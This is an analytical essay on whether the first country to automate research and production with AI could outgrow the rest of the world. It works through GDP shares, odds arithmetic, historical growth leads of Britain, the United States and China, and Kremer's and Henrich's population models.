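# Could One Country Come to Produce Most of the World's Output Through AI?

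## What it means for one country to produce most of the world's output

Economic dominance through artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that the first country to automate its research and production grows so much faster than the others that it ends up producing most of the world's output. Today an economy can use its savings to build more machines, but not more workers. If AI and robots could do the work of scientists, engineers and factory workers, a country could use part of its output to build more of them, which would raise its output and let it build still more. A country that reached this point before its rivals (the leader) might pull away from its nearest competitor (the follower), and in time from all other countries combined (the rest of the world).

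People care about this mostly because of what such a country could do with its position. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other things that is "sufficient to enable [its holder] to achieve complete world domination". The obvious way to get there is military, but Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), asked whether a country could get there by growth alone, without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. He tentatively concluded that the United States or China probably could, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading abroad.

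Davidson calls the essay speculative, and he sets aside the large question of whether other countries would go to war to stop the leader. Bostrom's definition of decisive strategic advantage concerns the ability to dominate, while a share of world output measures only what a country produced in a given year. A country with 99% of output could presumably build more weapons than everyone else, but a small state with nuclear missiles might still deter it. A very large share is better understood as a likely source of decisive strategic advantage than as the advantage itself.

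Governments have discussed a milder version of the idea. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of the 2026 Economic Report of the President, asks whether AI could bring a second "Great Divergence", like the one in the nineteenth century when industrialising countries pulled ahead of the others.

### Measuring a country's share

The usual measure of output is gross domestic product (GDP), which Our World in Data describes as the total income earned from producing goods and services in an economic territory. Because GDP counts production by location, a car plant in Germany adds to German GDP even if Americans own it.

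Economists compare countries' output by converting it to a common currency. They use either market exchange rates, the rates at which currencies trade, or purchasing power parity (PPP), which adjusts for price differences between countries. A haircut in Chengdu costs less than the same haircut in Chicago, so it counts as less output at market rates, but the two count as roughly equal at PPP.

Which country is largest depends on how output is converted to a common currency. In October 2026, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) projected that the United States would produce $32.64 trillion that year at market exchange rates and China $21.55 trillion. Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026) puts the world total at just over $128 trillion, which makes the US share about 25% and China's about 17%. At purchasing power parity, the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) puts China ahead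 in 2025, with 19.6% of world output to the United States' 14.6%.

The American share is smaller at PPP mostly because measured world output is larger. PPP figures use a unit with the buying power of a dollar inside the United States, so American output is about the same size on both measures, while the output of poorer countries is larger at PPP. World output in 2025 was $118 trillion at market rates and $210 trillion at PPP, according to the growth tables in the IMF's *Statistical Appendix*. The American share of the PPP total is 14.6%, or $30.7 trillion, which is 26% of the total at market rates.

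PPP seems the better measure for a question about production, and Our World in Data recommends it for comparing the output of economies. Market rates are a better guide to what a country can buy from others, such as oil or chip-making machines. The difference is large enough to affect arguments. Forethought, for instance, counts the United States and its allies as already producing more than half of world GDP. At PPP, the 43 economies that the IMF classes as advanced together produce 39.4% of world GDP, so an American-led bloc would need many poorer members to produce more than half.

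### Odds, and three different thresholds

Shares are awkward for thinking about growth, because they cannot exceed 100% and they move more and more slowly as they get near it. Odds are easier. If a country's share is s, its odds are s/(1−s), which is its output divided by everyone else's. A country with a quarter of world output has odds of one to three, or 0.33. Each year the odds change by a simple rule:

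new odds = old odds × (1 + the country's growth rate) / (1 + the growth rate of everyone else)

The growth gap, the difference between the two growth rates, therefore determines how fast the odds change. A modest gap can have a large effect over time. The European Union's share of world GDP, for example, fell from 27% in 1980 to 14% in 2025, according to the White House. Its odds fell from 0.37 to 0.16, which requires a growth gap of about 1.8 percentage points a year over those 45 years (own calculation).

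Discussions of economic dominance often run together three thresholds that are far apart when one measures them in odds.

The lowest threshold is to have a larger share of world output than any other country. The United States meets it at market exchange rates and China at purchasing power parity, but neither dominates the world as a result.

The next threshold is producing more than half of the world's output, which means odds above 1, or more than all other countries combined. Forethought puts much weight on this threshold. Until the leader crosses it, the countries left behind could trade with one another and form a combined economy larger than the leader's, but afterward no coalition of them can match its size.

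The highest threshold is producing more than 99% of the world's output, or odds of 99 to 1. Davidson's main argument leads to this outcome if nothing interrupts the process it describes, and this threshold is the closest to what Bostrom had in mind. The exact number is arbitrary. Davidson's own conclusion uses 90%, which means odds of only 9 to 1, one eleventh as high.

The table gives the distance to the two higher thresholds, calculated from the shares above.

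| | Share | Odds | Rise in odds to reach half | Rise in odds to reach 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, market rates (2026) | 25.5% | 0.34 | 2.9 times | 289 times |
| China, market rates (2026) | 16.8% | 0.20 | 4.9 times | 489 times |
| United States, PPP (2025) | 14.6% | 0.17 | 5.8 times | 579 times |
| China, PPP (2025) | 19.6% | 0.24 | 4.1 times | 406 times |

At market exchange rates, US output relative to the rest of the world's would have to double about one and a half times for the country to produce half of world output, and then between six and seven more times for it to produce 99%. An argument that a country could reach 55% or 60% therefore doesn't explain most of the relative growth needed to reach 99%.

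One country could produce most of the world's output without other countries getting poorer. If the rest of the world stayed at its present $95 trillion, the United States would reach 99% of world output once it produced about $9,440 trillion. But the gap in output per person would be enormous. The United States has 4.3% of the world's population, and at purchasing power parity it now produces about 3.8 times as much per person as the average for everyone else. If it produced half of world output, the ratio would be 22, and at 99% it would be about 2,200. For China, which has 17.5% of the world's people, the ratio is now only 1.15, and it would be roughly 4.7 at half of world output and 470 at 99% (own calculations from IMF population shares).

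### Three kinds of growth

Whether a lead widens by itself depends on how growth rates change over time. In exponential growth, the percentage rate is constant, and so is the doubling time. Forethought puts the doubling time of national economies in recent history at roughly 30 years, or about 2.3% growth a year. At that rate, an economy that starts at 100 reaches 200 after 30 years, 400 after 60 and 800 after 90. If two countries both grow at this rate, the ratio between their economies stays fixed, so an American economy eight times the size of the British one remains eight times the size.

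Growth is superexponential when the percentage growth rate rises over time, so that each doubling takes less time than the one before. Suppose an economy starts at 100 and grows by 2% in the first year, 3% in the second, 4% in the third, and so on. Over the first four years it grows to 102, 105.1, 109.3 and 114.7. It passes 200 in the eleventh year, 400 in the sixteenth and 800 in the twentieth.

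Hyperbolic growth is a special case in which the growth rate rises with the size of the economy. The equation is

dY/dt = kY^(1+b)

where Y is output, k is a constant that sets the initial speed, and b is the feedback exponent, a number for how strongly the growth rate responds to size. With b = 0 this is ordinary exponential growth. With b = 1, an economy of twice the size grows at twice the percentage rate. Let it start at 100 and grow at 2%. It reaches 200 after 25 years and is then growing at 4%. It reaches 400 after 37.5 years, 800 after 43.75 and 1,600 after about 46.9. Every doubling takes half as long as the last, and the times add up to 50 years, at which point the equation gives infinite output. Real economies would run out of something before then, so the equation can only describe a stretch of history. With a weaker feedback of b = 0.5, each doubling takes about 71% as long as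 the previous one.

Davidson's argument relies on hyperbolic growth, in which the larger of two economies on the same accelerating path always grows faster. A country could also come to dominate without hyperbolic growth if it kept growing faster than the rest of the world. If the United States grew at 4% a year indefinitely and everyone else at 2%, it would pass half of world output at market rates after about 55 years and 99% after about 290 (own calculation). Under exponential growth, however, being larger does not make an economy grow faster, so something else would have to sustain the gap.

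### What the outcome depends on

A leader could reach any of the three thresholds, depending on six factors. The strength of the feedback from output to growth determines whether an early lead widens or merely persists. The length of the head start determines how far ahead the leader gets before other countries automate too, and they can shorten it by buying, copying or stealing the technology. Trade spreads the gains from automation to the leader's partners and lets other countries grow as one large economy. Supply chains for goods such as advanced chips run through many countries, so a leader that cut itself off would have to rebuild many steps of production at home. Territory limits how much energy, land and ore a country has, unless it can move industry into space. Finally, ownership can separate where goods are made from who earns the income, so a country's residents might receive most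 of the world's income while producing a much smaller share of its output at home.

### What economists expect

Forethought acknowledges that most economists do not expect even AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do all the cognitive work people do) to speed up growth very much. Official forecasts show no sign of an acceleration either. In October 2026 the IMF expected world growth of 3.1% that year and 3.4% in 2027 (Global Times, *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct*, 2026). In its April tables, which run to 2031, the IMF projected growth in that final year of 3.1% for the world, 3.3% for China and 1.8% for the United States, which would reduce the American share of world output at purchasing power parity.

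AI is already affecting which countries grow. In the October forecast, 32 economies accounted for 95% of world growth, compared with 54 in April. Fortune's *Just 32 countries account for 95% of global economic growth, IMF warns* (2026) attributes the widening divide to the AI boom and high energy costs. But when world growth is slow, even concentrated growth changes countries' shares of output slowly. If a country with a quarter of world output captured all of one year's 3.1% growth, its share would rise to 27.3%.

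Published estimates of what AI will add to GDP vary widely. In a collection compiled by the White House, the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate is near the bottom, at 0.9 to 1.6% for the United States over ten years. Goldman Sachs expects 7% worldwide over the same period, and Aldasoro and colleagues, in a paper for the Bank for International Settlements, estimate 20 to 45% for the United States. The White House thinks the lowest figures are already out of date, because AI investment alone added to GDP at an annual rate of 1.3% in the first half of 2025. This objection is weak, because spending during a building boom is different from a lasting rise in what the economy can produce. Even the highest estimate is far too small for economic dominance. If the United States gained the full 45% and every other country gained nothing, the American share of world output at market exchange rates would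 rise from 25.5% to about 33%.

These estimates all assume that AI replaces only part of human labour, but the claim about dominance concerns what happens if it replaces nearly all of it. The White House cites a 2001 model by the economist Robin Hanson in which machines can do every human task and the world economy grows by 45% a year. If one country alone grew at that rate, starting from the American share of world output at market exchange rates, while the rest of the world continued to grow at 3%, it would pass half of world output in a little over three years and 99% in about seventeen (own calculation).

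## Britain, the United States and China: the largest shares on record and the growth leads behind them

No large economy has ever grown anywhere near 45% a year, and probably no country has produced half of the world's output. History still gives a baseline for the AI case because it shows how large a share single countries have reached, how much faster than the rest of the world they grew on the way, and for how long.

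Most of the long-run figures come from the economist Angus Maddison, who estimated world population and output back to the year 1. His *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD* (2003) measures output at purchasing power parity (PPP), in 1990 dollars, so his shares can be compared with today's PPP shares but not with shares at market exchange rates.

### Peak shares

The largest share of world output in Maddison's tables is 32.9%, which China had in 1820 and India had in the year 1. However, Chase-Dunn, Giem and colleagues (2002), in *The Trajectory of the United States in the World-System*, point out that Maddison's "China" and "India" are regions that were not always single states.

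China's share in 1820 came largely from its population and had little to do with a growth lead, because in a mostly agricultural world a country's output depended largely on how many people it had. China had 36.6% of the world's people, and its output per person was $600, about 10% below the world average of $667 (own calculation). Population also largely explains the shares of the older empires in *The most powerful economic empires of all time* (Matthews, 2014), which gives Rome and Song China 25 to 30% each and Mughal India 25%.

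By 1950 China's share had fallen to 4.5%. Its output was slightly higher than in 1820, but output in the rest of the world had grown about elevenfold.

Britain's peak was much lower. Maddison gives it 1.1% of world output in 1500, 2.9% in 1700, 5.2% in 1820 and 9.0% in 1870. Chase-Dunn and colleagues, who calculated shares year by year, put the peak at 9% in 1899. Britain had only about 2.5% of the world's people at the time, so its output per person was well above the world average. British investors also owned a great deal abroad, which GDP leaves out.

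The British Empire was larger, at 21% of world output around 1870 according to Matthews. Adding India's 12.1% in Maddison's table to Britain's 9.0% gives the same figure, so India alone accounted for more than half of it. Britain gained India by conquest, and India's share of world output fell throughout the nineteenth century.

The United States produced 1.8% of world output in 1820, 8.8% in 1870, 18.9% in 1913 and 27.3% in 1950. In 1950 it had 6% of the world's people and produced about 4.5 times the world average per person. A country that pulled ahead through AI would be more like the United States in 1950 than China in 1820, because its share would come more from high output per person than from a large population.

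### Did the United States produce half of the world's output in 1945?

Maddison puts the United States' share of world output in 1950 at little more than a quarter. Many popular accounts say the country once produced half. Matthews, for example, gives 50% for around 1950, "by some estimates", without saying whose.

Part of the difference could be timing, since Europe and Japan had already begun to recover by 1950. But Chase-Dunn and colleagues find that the American share peaked at only 35%, in 1944, and then fell rapidly. Their yearly figures are rough because they had to interpolate world output between the years for which Maddison estimated it, and interpolation could easily miss a wartime collapse. But for the American share to have been 50%, the rest of the world's output in 1944 would have to have been 46% lower than they assumed (own calculation).

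The claim more likely comes from figures for industry alone. Gordon and Bernstein (2012) put the American share of world industrial production at roughly 45% in 1948. Industrial production leaves out farming and most services, and farming was a large part of what poorer countries produced.

The American share is also larger at market exchange rates than at purchasing power parity (PPP). The Dupuy Institute's *U.S. versus The World (GDP)* (2018), using World Bank figures in current dollars, gives the United States 40% of world GDP in 1960 and 39% in 1970. Maddison's PPP shares are 27.3% for 1950 and 22.1% for 1973. If the share at market rates was still 40% in 1960, it may well have been close to half just after the war. So "half the world's output" seems about right for factory output and possible for total output at market rates, but too high for the volume of goods and services.

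The peak was also short, because other economies grew faster than America's. American output grew by 3.9% a year from 1950 to 1973, up from 2.8% over the previous four decades, but Western Europe's grew by 4.8% and Japan's by 9.3%. *Accommodating Emerging Giants in the Global Economy*, an IMF paper, attributes most of the decline in the American share to other countries catching up in productivity, first Western Europe and Japan and later China.

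### How uncertain the old figures are

Maddison started from a comparison of price levels in 1990 and worked backwards using estimates of each country's growth, so errors can build up the further back the figures go. He says the figures before 1820 involve more conjecture. Newer price data are available, but Jutta Bolt, an economic historian who works on the Maddison Project, the successor to his database, tested several ways of projecting incomes back in time and concluded that the 1990 comparison is probably still the best compromise.

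The most important dispute here is over how rich China was compared with Western Europe around 1800. The historian Kenneth Pomeranz argued in *The Great Divergence* that their average incomes were comparable as late as the end of the eighteenth century. The economic historian Paul Bairoch also once estimated that they were about equal in 1800. Maddison thinks Western Europe was twice as rich by 1820. He argues that in 1800 Western Europeans were three times as likely as Chinese people to live in towns, that a smaller share worked in farming, and that Chinese life expectancy was only two thirds of the European level. He also notes that Bairoch's last major work came much closer to Maddison's view, and that Pomeranz in places limits his claim to China's richest regions.

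The largest national share on record depends heavily on how China's output per person compared with Western Europe's in 1820. If we raise China's figure to Maddison's $1,204 for Western Europe and leave the rest of his table alone, China's output rises from $229 billion to $459 billion, the world total rises from $695 billion to $925 billion, and China's share becomes 49.6%. If we instead lower Western Europe's figure to China's $600, China's share is 37.2% (own calculations). I would not put much weight on the higher share, since it depends on the strongest version of the claim being literally true, but the largest national share in history could be anything from a third to nearly a half.

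British figures are also disputed, though less so. The economist Leandro Prados estimated that British output per person in 1820 was slightly below the American level, while Maddison puts it 36% above. Using Prados's estimate would cut Britain's share in that year from 5.2% to 3.8% (own calculation). Maddison considers Prados's method too unreliable for dates that early.

### How long a constant growth gap takes

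With shares and dates one can work out how much faster a country grew than everyone else, and how long the same lead would take to carry it past half. Let the leader's output grow at a rate r + g and everyone else's at r, so that g is the growth gap. After t years the leader's output has multiplied by e^((r+g)t) and everyone else's by e^(rt). Odds are the first divided by the second, so r cancels out:

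odds after t years = s/(1−s) × e^(gt)

Here s is the share at the start. The leader reaches half of world output when its odds are 1, which happens after

t = ln((1−s)/s) / g

For a starting share of 25%, (1−s)/s is 3 and its logarithm is about 1.10. With a growth gap of 3 percentage points, the time t to reach 50% is 1.10/0.03, or about 37 years. For a higher target, the numerator also includes the logarithm of the target odds. At 99% the odds are 99, so the numerator is ln(3 × 99), or about 5.69.

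| Growth gap (points a year) | Years from 25% to half | Years from 25% to 90% | Years from 25% to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 330 | 569 |
| 3 | 37 | 110 | 190 |
| 5 | 22 | 66 | 114 |
| 10 | 11 | 33 | 57 |
| 25 | 4.4 | 13 | 23 |

The time a leading country needs to raise its share of world output from one level to another depends only on the gap between its growth rate and the rest of the world's. A leader growing at 4% while others grow at 1% gains share as fast as one growing at 13% while others grow at 10%. If the gap stays constant, going from half of world output to 99% takes about four times as long as going from a quarter to half.

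The starting share matters less than one might expect. The United States produces about 25% of world output at market exchange rates, but 14.6% at purchasing power parity (PPP). If its economy grew 3 percentage points a year faster than the rest of the world's, it would reach half of world output in 37 years starting from the higher share and 59 years starting from the lower one.

The formula uses continuously compounded rates. For ordinary annual rates a and b, the gap is ln((1+a)/(1+b)), which is close to a − b when growth is slow but smaller when growth is fast. If the leader grows at 28% a year and everyone else at 3%, the gap is 21.7 points instead of 25, and the leader takes 5.1 years instead of 4.4 to reach half of world output.

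### The gaps that countries have sustained

Running the formula backwards gives the average growth gap from a country's shares at two dates. In 1820 Britain produced $36.2 billion and the rest of the world $659.1 billion, so Britain's odds were 0.0550. In 1870 the figures were $100.2 billion and $1,012.5 billion, so its odds were 0.0989. The average gap was ln(0.0989/0.0550) divided by 50 years, or about 1.2 percentage points a year. The table applies the same method to the periods in which each country gained share (own calculations from Maddison's output figures).

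| Country | Period | Share at start and end | Average gap (points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1500–1700 | 1.1% to 2.9% | 0.5 |
| Britain | 1700–1820 | 2.9% to 5.2% | 0.5 |
| Britain | 1820–1870 | 5.2% to 9.0% | 1.2 |
| United States | 1820–1870 | 1.8% to 8.8% | 3.3 |
| United States | 1870–1913 | 8.8% to 18.9% | 2.0 |
| United States | 1913–1950 | 18.9% to 27.3% | 1.3 |
| China | 1700–1820 | 22.3% to 32.9% | 0.4 |
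| China | 1973–2001 | 4.6% to 12.3% | 3.8 |

China has probably done even better since. Fortune (2026) puts its share at about 19.45% in 2024, nearly three times its share in 2000. An exact tripling would imply a growth lead of 5.2 percentage points a year, so the actual lead was slightly smaller. A lead of about 5 points for 24 years is the largest lasting one in this record. The 2000 share implied by these figures, under 7%, is far below Maddison's 12.3% for 2001, so the two series shouldn't be joined.

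If China kept up that growth lead, its share of world output at PPP would rise from 19.6% now to half in about 28 years. The IMF's growth projections for 2031 imply a lead of only about a quarter of a percentage point, and at that pace the same rise would take more than 500 years.

The three largest gaps on record are all for countries that started with less than 10% of world output, and none came mainly from being ahead in technology. Between 1820 and 1870 the American population quadrupled, while the rest of the world's grew by about a fifth. This difference accounts for 2.4 points of the 3.3-point American gap (own calculation). China's population grew more slowly than the world's between 1973 and 2001, so its gap came entirely from output per person. But China was adopting methods that richer countries already used, which a country at the technological frontier cannot do.

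The American case gives more support to the claim about AI. The largest gap the United States had came from adding workers, and AI systems and robots could add them much faster than births or immigration can. But the gap shrank as the country grew, from 3.3 points to 2.0 and then 1.3, and it turned negative after 1950.

As a group, Western Europe, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand passed half of world output in the industrial era, rising from 25% in 1820 to 54% in 1913. Over those 93 years, their combined output grew on average 1.4 percentage points a year faster than the rest of the world's. By the formula, that lead would take them past half in about 1900 (own calculations). This is the closest historical case to what an AI leader would have to do, and the group started from almost exactly the American share today. But it took about 80 years, and it happened because industrial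 technology spread from Britain to many countries, which left no single country with more than a fifth of world output.

### Britain's eightfold rise as a model for AI

Davidson uses Britain to argue that an AI leader could plausibly produce more than half of world output. Britain's share rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from 1% to 8%. The United States now produces about a quarter of world output, so the ratio of its output to the rest of the world's is 1 to 3. An eightfold increase in that ratio would make it 8 to 3, a share of 8/11, or just under 73% (Davidson rounds it to 72%). China's ratio starts at 1 to 4, and the same increase would make it 8 to 4, a share of two thirds.

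Davidson is right to multiply the ratio of a country's output to the rest of the world's, rather than the country's share of world output, because eight times a 25% share would be 200%. Maddison's figures give a slightly larger increase for Britain, whose ratio rose 8.6-fold between 1500 and 1870.

The choice of dates is harder to defend. Davidson says the eightfold rise happened during the industrial revolution, but it is counted from 1500, which is more than two centuries too early. By 1820 Britain's odds had already risen 4.8-fold. From 1700 to 1870 they rose 3.3-fold, and the same rise would put the United States at 53%. From 1820 to 1870 they rose 1.8-fold, which would put the United States at 37.5%. American odds rose about 20-fold between 1820 and 1950, and a second rise of that size would put the United States at 87% (own calculations). Because the results range from 37.5% to 87%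 depending on the dates and country chosen, the method is not much help in predicting an AI leader's share.

The eightfold rise in the ratio also took 400 years, which requires a growth gap of only 0.52 percentage points a year. To do the same in 20 years, a country would need a gap of 10.4 points, twice what China has managed since 2000. Using the analogy therefore means assuming most of what needs to be shown, that AI would compress four centuries of relative growth into a few decades.

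Britain also started very small. Even when it produced 8% of world output, the rest of the world's economy was more than eleven times the size of its own, and could supply it with cotton and food and buy its manufactured goods. If the United States produced 73% of world output, the rest of the world's economy would be three eighths the size of its own. It could not rely on foreign suppliers and customers to the same extent, and would have to produce far more of what it needed at home.

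About half of Britain's gain in its share of world output between 1500 and 1870 came from population, which rose from 0.9% to 2.5% of the world total. The other half came from a rise in output per person relative to the world average (own calculation, in logarithms). An AI leader could in principle gain in the same two ways, with machines adding to its workforce and research raising what each worker or machine produced.

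### The White House on a second Great Divergence

The White House chapter on whether AI might cause a second Great Divergence grew out of *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*, a paper the Council of Economic Advisers published in January 2026. The Council advises the US president on economics, and both documents also promote the administration's AI policies. Both start from the convergence of the last 25 years, when the richest countries grew more slowly than many developing ones. A second divergence would have to reverse that trend.

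The two documents compare countries on investment, performance and use, but neither forecasts how countries' shares will change. The size of the American lead depends heavily on which of the three measures is used.

The American lead in AI is largest in investment. American companies received $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, against $9 billion for China in second place, though the White House also cites an estimate of $56 billion in Chinese public spending for 2025. The United States had about 74% of the world's computing capacity for AI in May 2025, but that figure is uncertain because the underlying data covered only 10 to 20% of the world's clusters of AI chips.

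The lead in performance was much smaller. Seven countries had models among the top 200, and the one furthest behind, Israel, trailed the American frontier by only 11 months. Use was even more spread out. The United States accounted for 19% of traffic to ChatGPT, and middle-income countries for half of all use of generative AI in 2024. Use may matter most for shares of world output, since a factory in Brazil that becomes more productive with an American model adds to Brazilian GDP.

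In the Council's one comparison of growth rates, members of Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains, grew by an average of 2.5% a year between late 2022 and the third quarter of 2025, compared with 1.1% for the G7 group of large rich economies. This is weak evidence about AI because the United States and Japan belong to both groups and the period is under three years.

The Council's highest estimate for narrow AI, a 45% gain in American GDP over ten years, would give the United States a growth lead of 3.7 percentage points a year if no other country gained anything (own calculation). That would match the leads in the best periods of American and Chinese history, but only for a decade.

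The Council accepts that AI that could do everything people do would lead to "absolutely explosive growth" and calls it an important topic for further study, but leaves it "generally outside the scope" of the analysis. If one country grew at Hanson's 45% a year while everyone else kept growing at 3%, its growth lead would be about 34 points, roughly seven times the lead that China has sustained since 2000.

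## Continents and islands cut off from each other before 1500

Britain, the United States and China all traded with the countries they outgrew, and technology passed between them. Finding out what size alone does to growth requires places that had no contact with each other. When the last ice age ended, around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and flooded the land bridges between several inhabited regions. The people in these regions then developed almost entirely apart until Europeans arrived after 1492. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer used these regions to test whether places with more people advance faster.

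### Why more people might mean faster growth

Kremer's model combines an assumption about ideas with one about food. Any number of people can use an idea once somebody has had it, and everyone is equally likely to have one. A population twice as large therefore has twice as many ideas, and everyone in it can use all of them:

growth rate of technology = g × p

Here p is population and g is research productivity per person.

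The assumption about food comes from Thomas Malthus. Output Y depends on technology A, population p and land T:

Y = A × p^α × T^(1−α)

where α is between 0 and 1. Land is fixed, so output per person falls as people multiply. Populations grow when income per person is above a certain level and shrink when it is below, so better technology ends up feeding more people at the same income. If α is two thirds, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people. In general, population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology, which gives

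growth rate of population = g/(1−α) × p

This is hyperbolic growth with a feedback exponent b of 1. Output grows the same way as population, since income per person stays constant.

Separate evidence supports the assumption about food. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, compared countries before 1500 and found that those with better land and technology had denser populations but were not significantly richer per person.

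Growth would still accelerate if ideas got harder to find. If each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, the same number of inventors produces ever slower percentage growth, and b in Kremer's model falls from 1 to α, or about two thirds.

### World population and output over the long run

If the model is right, the world's population should have grown faster as it got larger, and over most of history it did. Kremer puts growth at 0.037% a year from 10,000 BC to the year 1, 0.073% from then until 1600, and about 2% in the 1960s. In his data, which go back a million years, each additional billion people is associated with about half a percentage point more growth a year, and population alone accounts for 92% of the variation in growth rates. When he estimated the exponent b from the data, he got values between 0.9 and 1.4.

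The acceleration was far from smooth. World population grew 3.4-fold between 1000 BC and the year 1 but only 1.6-fold in the next thousand years, even though it was much larger at the start of the second period (own calculation from Kremer's table). The figures before 200 BC are also based on archaeology instead of censuses.

In 1960 the engineers von Foerster, Mora and Amiot extrapolated this pattern to an infinite population on Friday 13 November 2026, presumably as a joke. The pattern broke in the late twentieth century, when population growth slowed while population kept rising. Kremer attributes the break to people having fewer children once they become rich enough, so that more output no longer leads to more inventors. AI could restore the feedback from output to research.

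In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), David Roodman fitted a hyperbolic model with random shocks to estimates of world output. In the fitted model, output almost certainly becomes infinite, with a median date of 2047. Roodman finds this implausible as a forecast but takes it as a sign that the world economy tends towards instability over the long run. He points out that adding natural resources to the model removes the infinities and can turn explosive growth into a collapse.

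In a newer version of the paper, Roodman (2026) reports that most observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predictions. Only a fifth should fall there if the model is well calibrated, so the fit is closer than it should be. Either the model includes too much randomness, or the early figures are smoother than history was.

The early figures are a problem for any such exercise because nobody measured world output before modern times. In *Estimating World GDP* (1998), DeLong took population figures from Kremer's paper and, in one of two methods, used population growth to infer income per person before 1820. A fit to output estimated this way is therefore not independent of the fit to population.

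The whole world is also a single case. Growth can accelerate worldwide while every country keeps the same share of output, so world totals cannot show whether a larger economy pulls away from a smaller one.

### Five regions in 1500

Kremer's model predicts that if two regions start with the same technology and population density, the one with more land will end up denser and more advanced, because it has more people and so more ideas. He tested this by comparing regions, and the table gives his figures for around 1500 and the densities his model predicts when he sets its one free constant to match the Old World.

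| Region | Land (million km²) | Population | People per km² | Predicted | Technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World (Europe, Asia, Africa) | 83.98 | 407 million | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) | Most advanced |
| Americas | 38.43 | 14 million | 0.36 | 0.056 | Farming, cities, elaborate calendars |
| Australia | 7.69 | 200,000 | 0.026 | 0.034 | Hunting and gathering |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 1,200–5,000 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 | Hunting and gathering, with fewer tools |
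| Flinders Island | 0.0007 | 0 | 0 | – | Population died out |

Flinders Island, near Tasmania, covers only about 680 square kilometres. Its population died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut the island off.

The regions rank in the same order by technology as by land area. Kremer calculates that if technology were unrelated to population, the chance of this match would be 1 in 24 for the four inhabited regions and 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

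The Old World has about 65% of the land in the table, so it also had about 65% of the people if density was the same everywhere at the start. By 1500 it had about 97%, and its odds had risen from 1.8 to 29 (own calculations). If incomes were roughly equal everywhere, as the model implies, its share of output was also about 97%. This is the closest any part of the world has come to the 99% threshold by outgrowing the rest, although the Old World was made up of many societies and began with well over half. Its share rose this far because the growth gap, which averaged just 0.024 percentage points a year, or about a twentieth of Britain's between 1500 and 1700, lasted for 11,500 years.

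In the model, most of the divergence comes late. The Old World is 1.4 times as densely populated as the Americas after 5,000 years, 4.4 times after 10,000 and 86 times after 11,500 (own calculation from Kremer's equation). For most of that time, an observer would have had little reason to expect one region to end up so far ahead.

The actual ratio in 1500 was about 13, so the model gets the order right but the size of the gap badly wrong. The constant that Kremer needs to match the Old World's density raises a worse problem. It implies that the Old World's population was growing by 1.4% a year in 1500, whereas his table gives 0.25% for the world, and that it would have become infinite in the 1570s (own calculation). Kremer calls his assumptions "heroic" and shows that different ones improve the fit. If world population in 10,000 BC was 10 million instead of 4 million, and sub-Saharan Africa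 counts as a separate region, the prediction for the Americas rises from 0.056 to about 0.2 people per square kilometre.

The population figures are uncertain, especially for the Americas, where the figure from Kremer's source is at the low end of a wide range. But the Americas would have needed about 186 million people to be as densely populated as the Old World (own calculation). Australia and Tasmania are harder to rank, because the range for Tasmania includes the Australian figure. Kremer argues that Tasmania was less densely populated relative to the quality of its land, since more than half of Australia is inhospitable desert.

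### What else differed between the regions

Five cases are very few, and the odds of 1 in 24 rule out chance but not other advantages of a large area, such as more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate. Nearly all the large animals that people have domesticated came from Eurasia, and none came from Australia.

Jared Diamond gives the best-known explanation of this kind. According to a summary of his article *Ten Thousand Years of Solitude*, his book *Guns, Germs and Steel* attributes Eurasia's dominance to its large size and common climate, which made it easy to share crops, animals and ideas. Eurasia stretches mainly from east to west, so a crop could spread a long way without leaving the climate it grew in. The Americas stretch from north to south, so crops spreading there soon reached a different climate.

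Climate also affected when people settled the land. *Holocene Demographic Changes and the Emergence of Complex Societies in Prehistoric Australia* (Williams, Ulm and colleagues, 2015) uses radiocarbon dates to show that people did not expand across much of Australia until after 9,000 years ago, when the climate improved. Kremer's assumption that every region was equally densely populated in 10,000 BC is therefore probably wrong for Australia.

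Kremer's and Diamond's explanations both depend on size, but they have different implications for AI. If the Old World led because it had more inventors, a country that builds millions of artificial researchers could get the same advantage. If the Old World led because it had better crops and animals, adding researchers would not reproduce that advantage. The regional data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

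### Tools in Tasmania and Oceania

Tasmania is a cleaner comparison, since it was once joined to Australia and its people began with much the same technology as those on the mainland. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, argued that isolation made Tasmanians lose some of it. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tool, while Aboriginal Australians 200 kilometres to the north had nearly all of these and hundreds more. At Rocky Cape in Tasmania, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago, and none after about 3,500 years ago. Fish bones disappeared from Tasmanian sites around the same time.

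Henrich explains the losses with a model of imperfect copying. Each learner tries to copy the most skilled person in the population. Most fall short, but a few do better by luck. The average change in skill from one generation to the next is

Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

where N is the number of people learning from each other, α is how far a typical copy falls short (unrelated to Kremer's α), and β is how much copies vary. In a large population somebody usually beats the old master, and the next generation copies that person. In a small one this happens too rarely, and the skill declines. For a hard skill with α eight times β, the population needs about 1,670 learners to keep it (own calculation). With 4,000 learners the skill improves, and with 1,000 it slowly disappears. Simple skills survive in much smaller groups, which would explain why Tasmanian stone tools kept improving.

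Other explanations are possible. Read (2006), in *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill*, argued that the Tasmanians' tools were adequate for what they did, and that skills more likely disappeared because people changed how they got their food. Henrich answered such arguments by comparing Tasmania with Tierra del Fuego, which is colder and where people also hunted seals and birds. The Fuegians had bows, nets, barbed spears and sewn clothing. There were at least twice as many Fuegians as Tasmanians, and they had contact with larger groups to the north.

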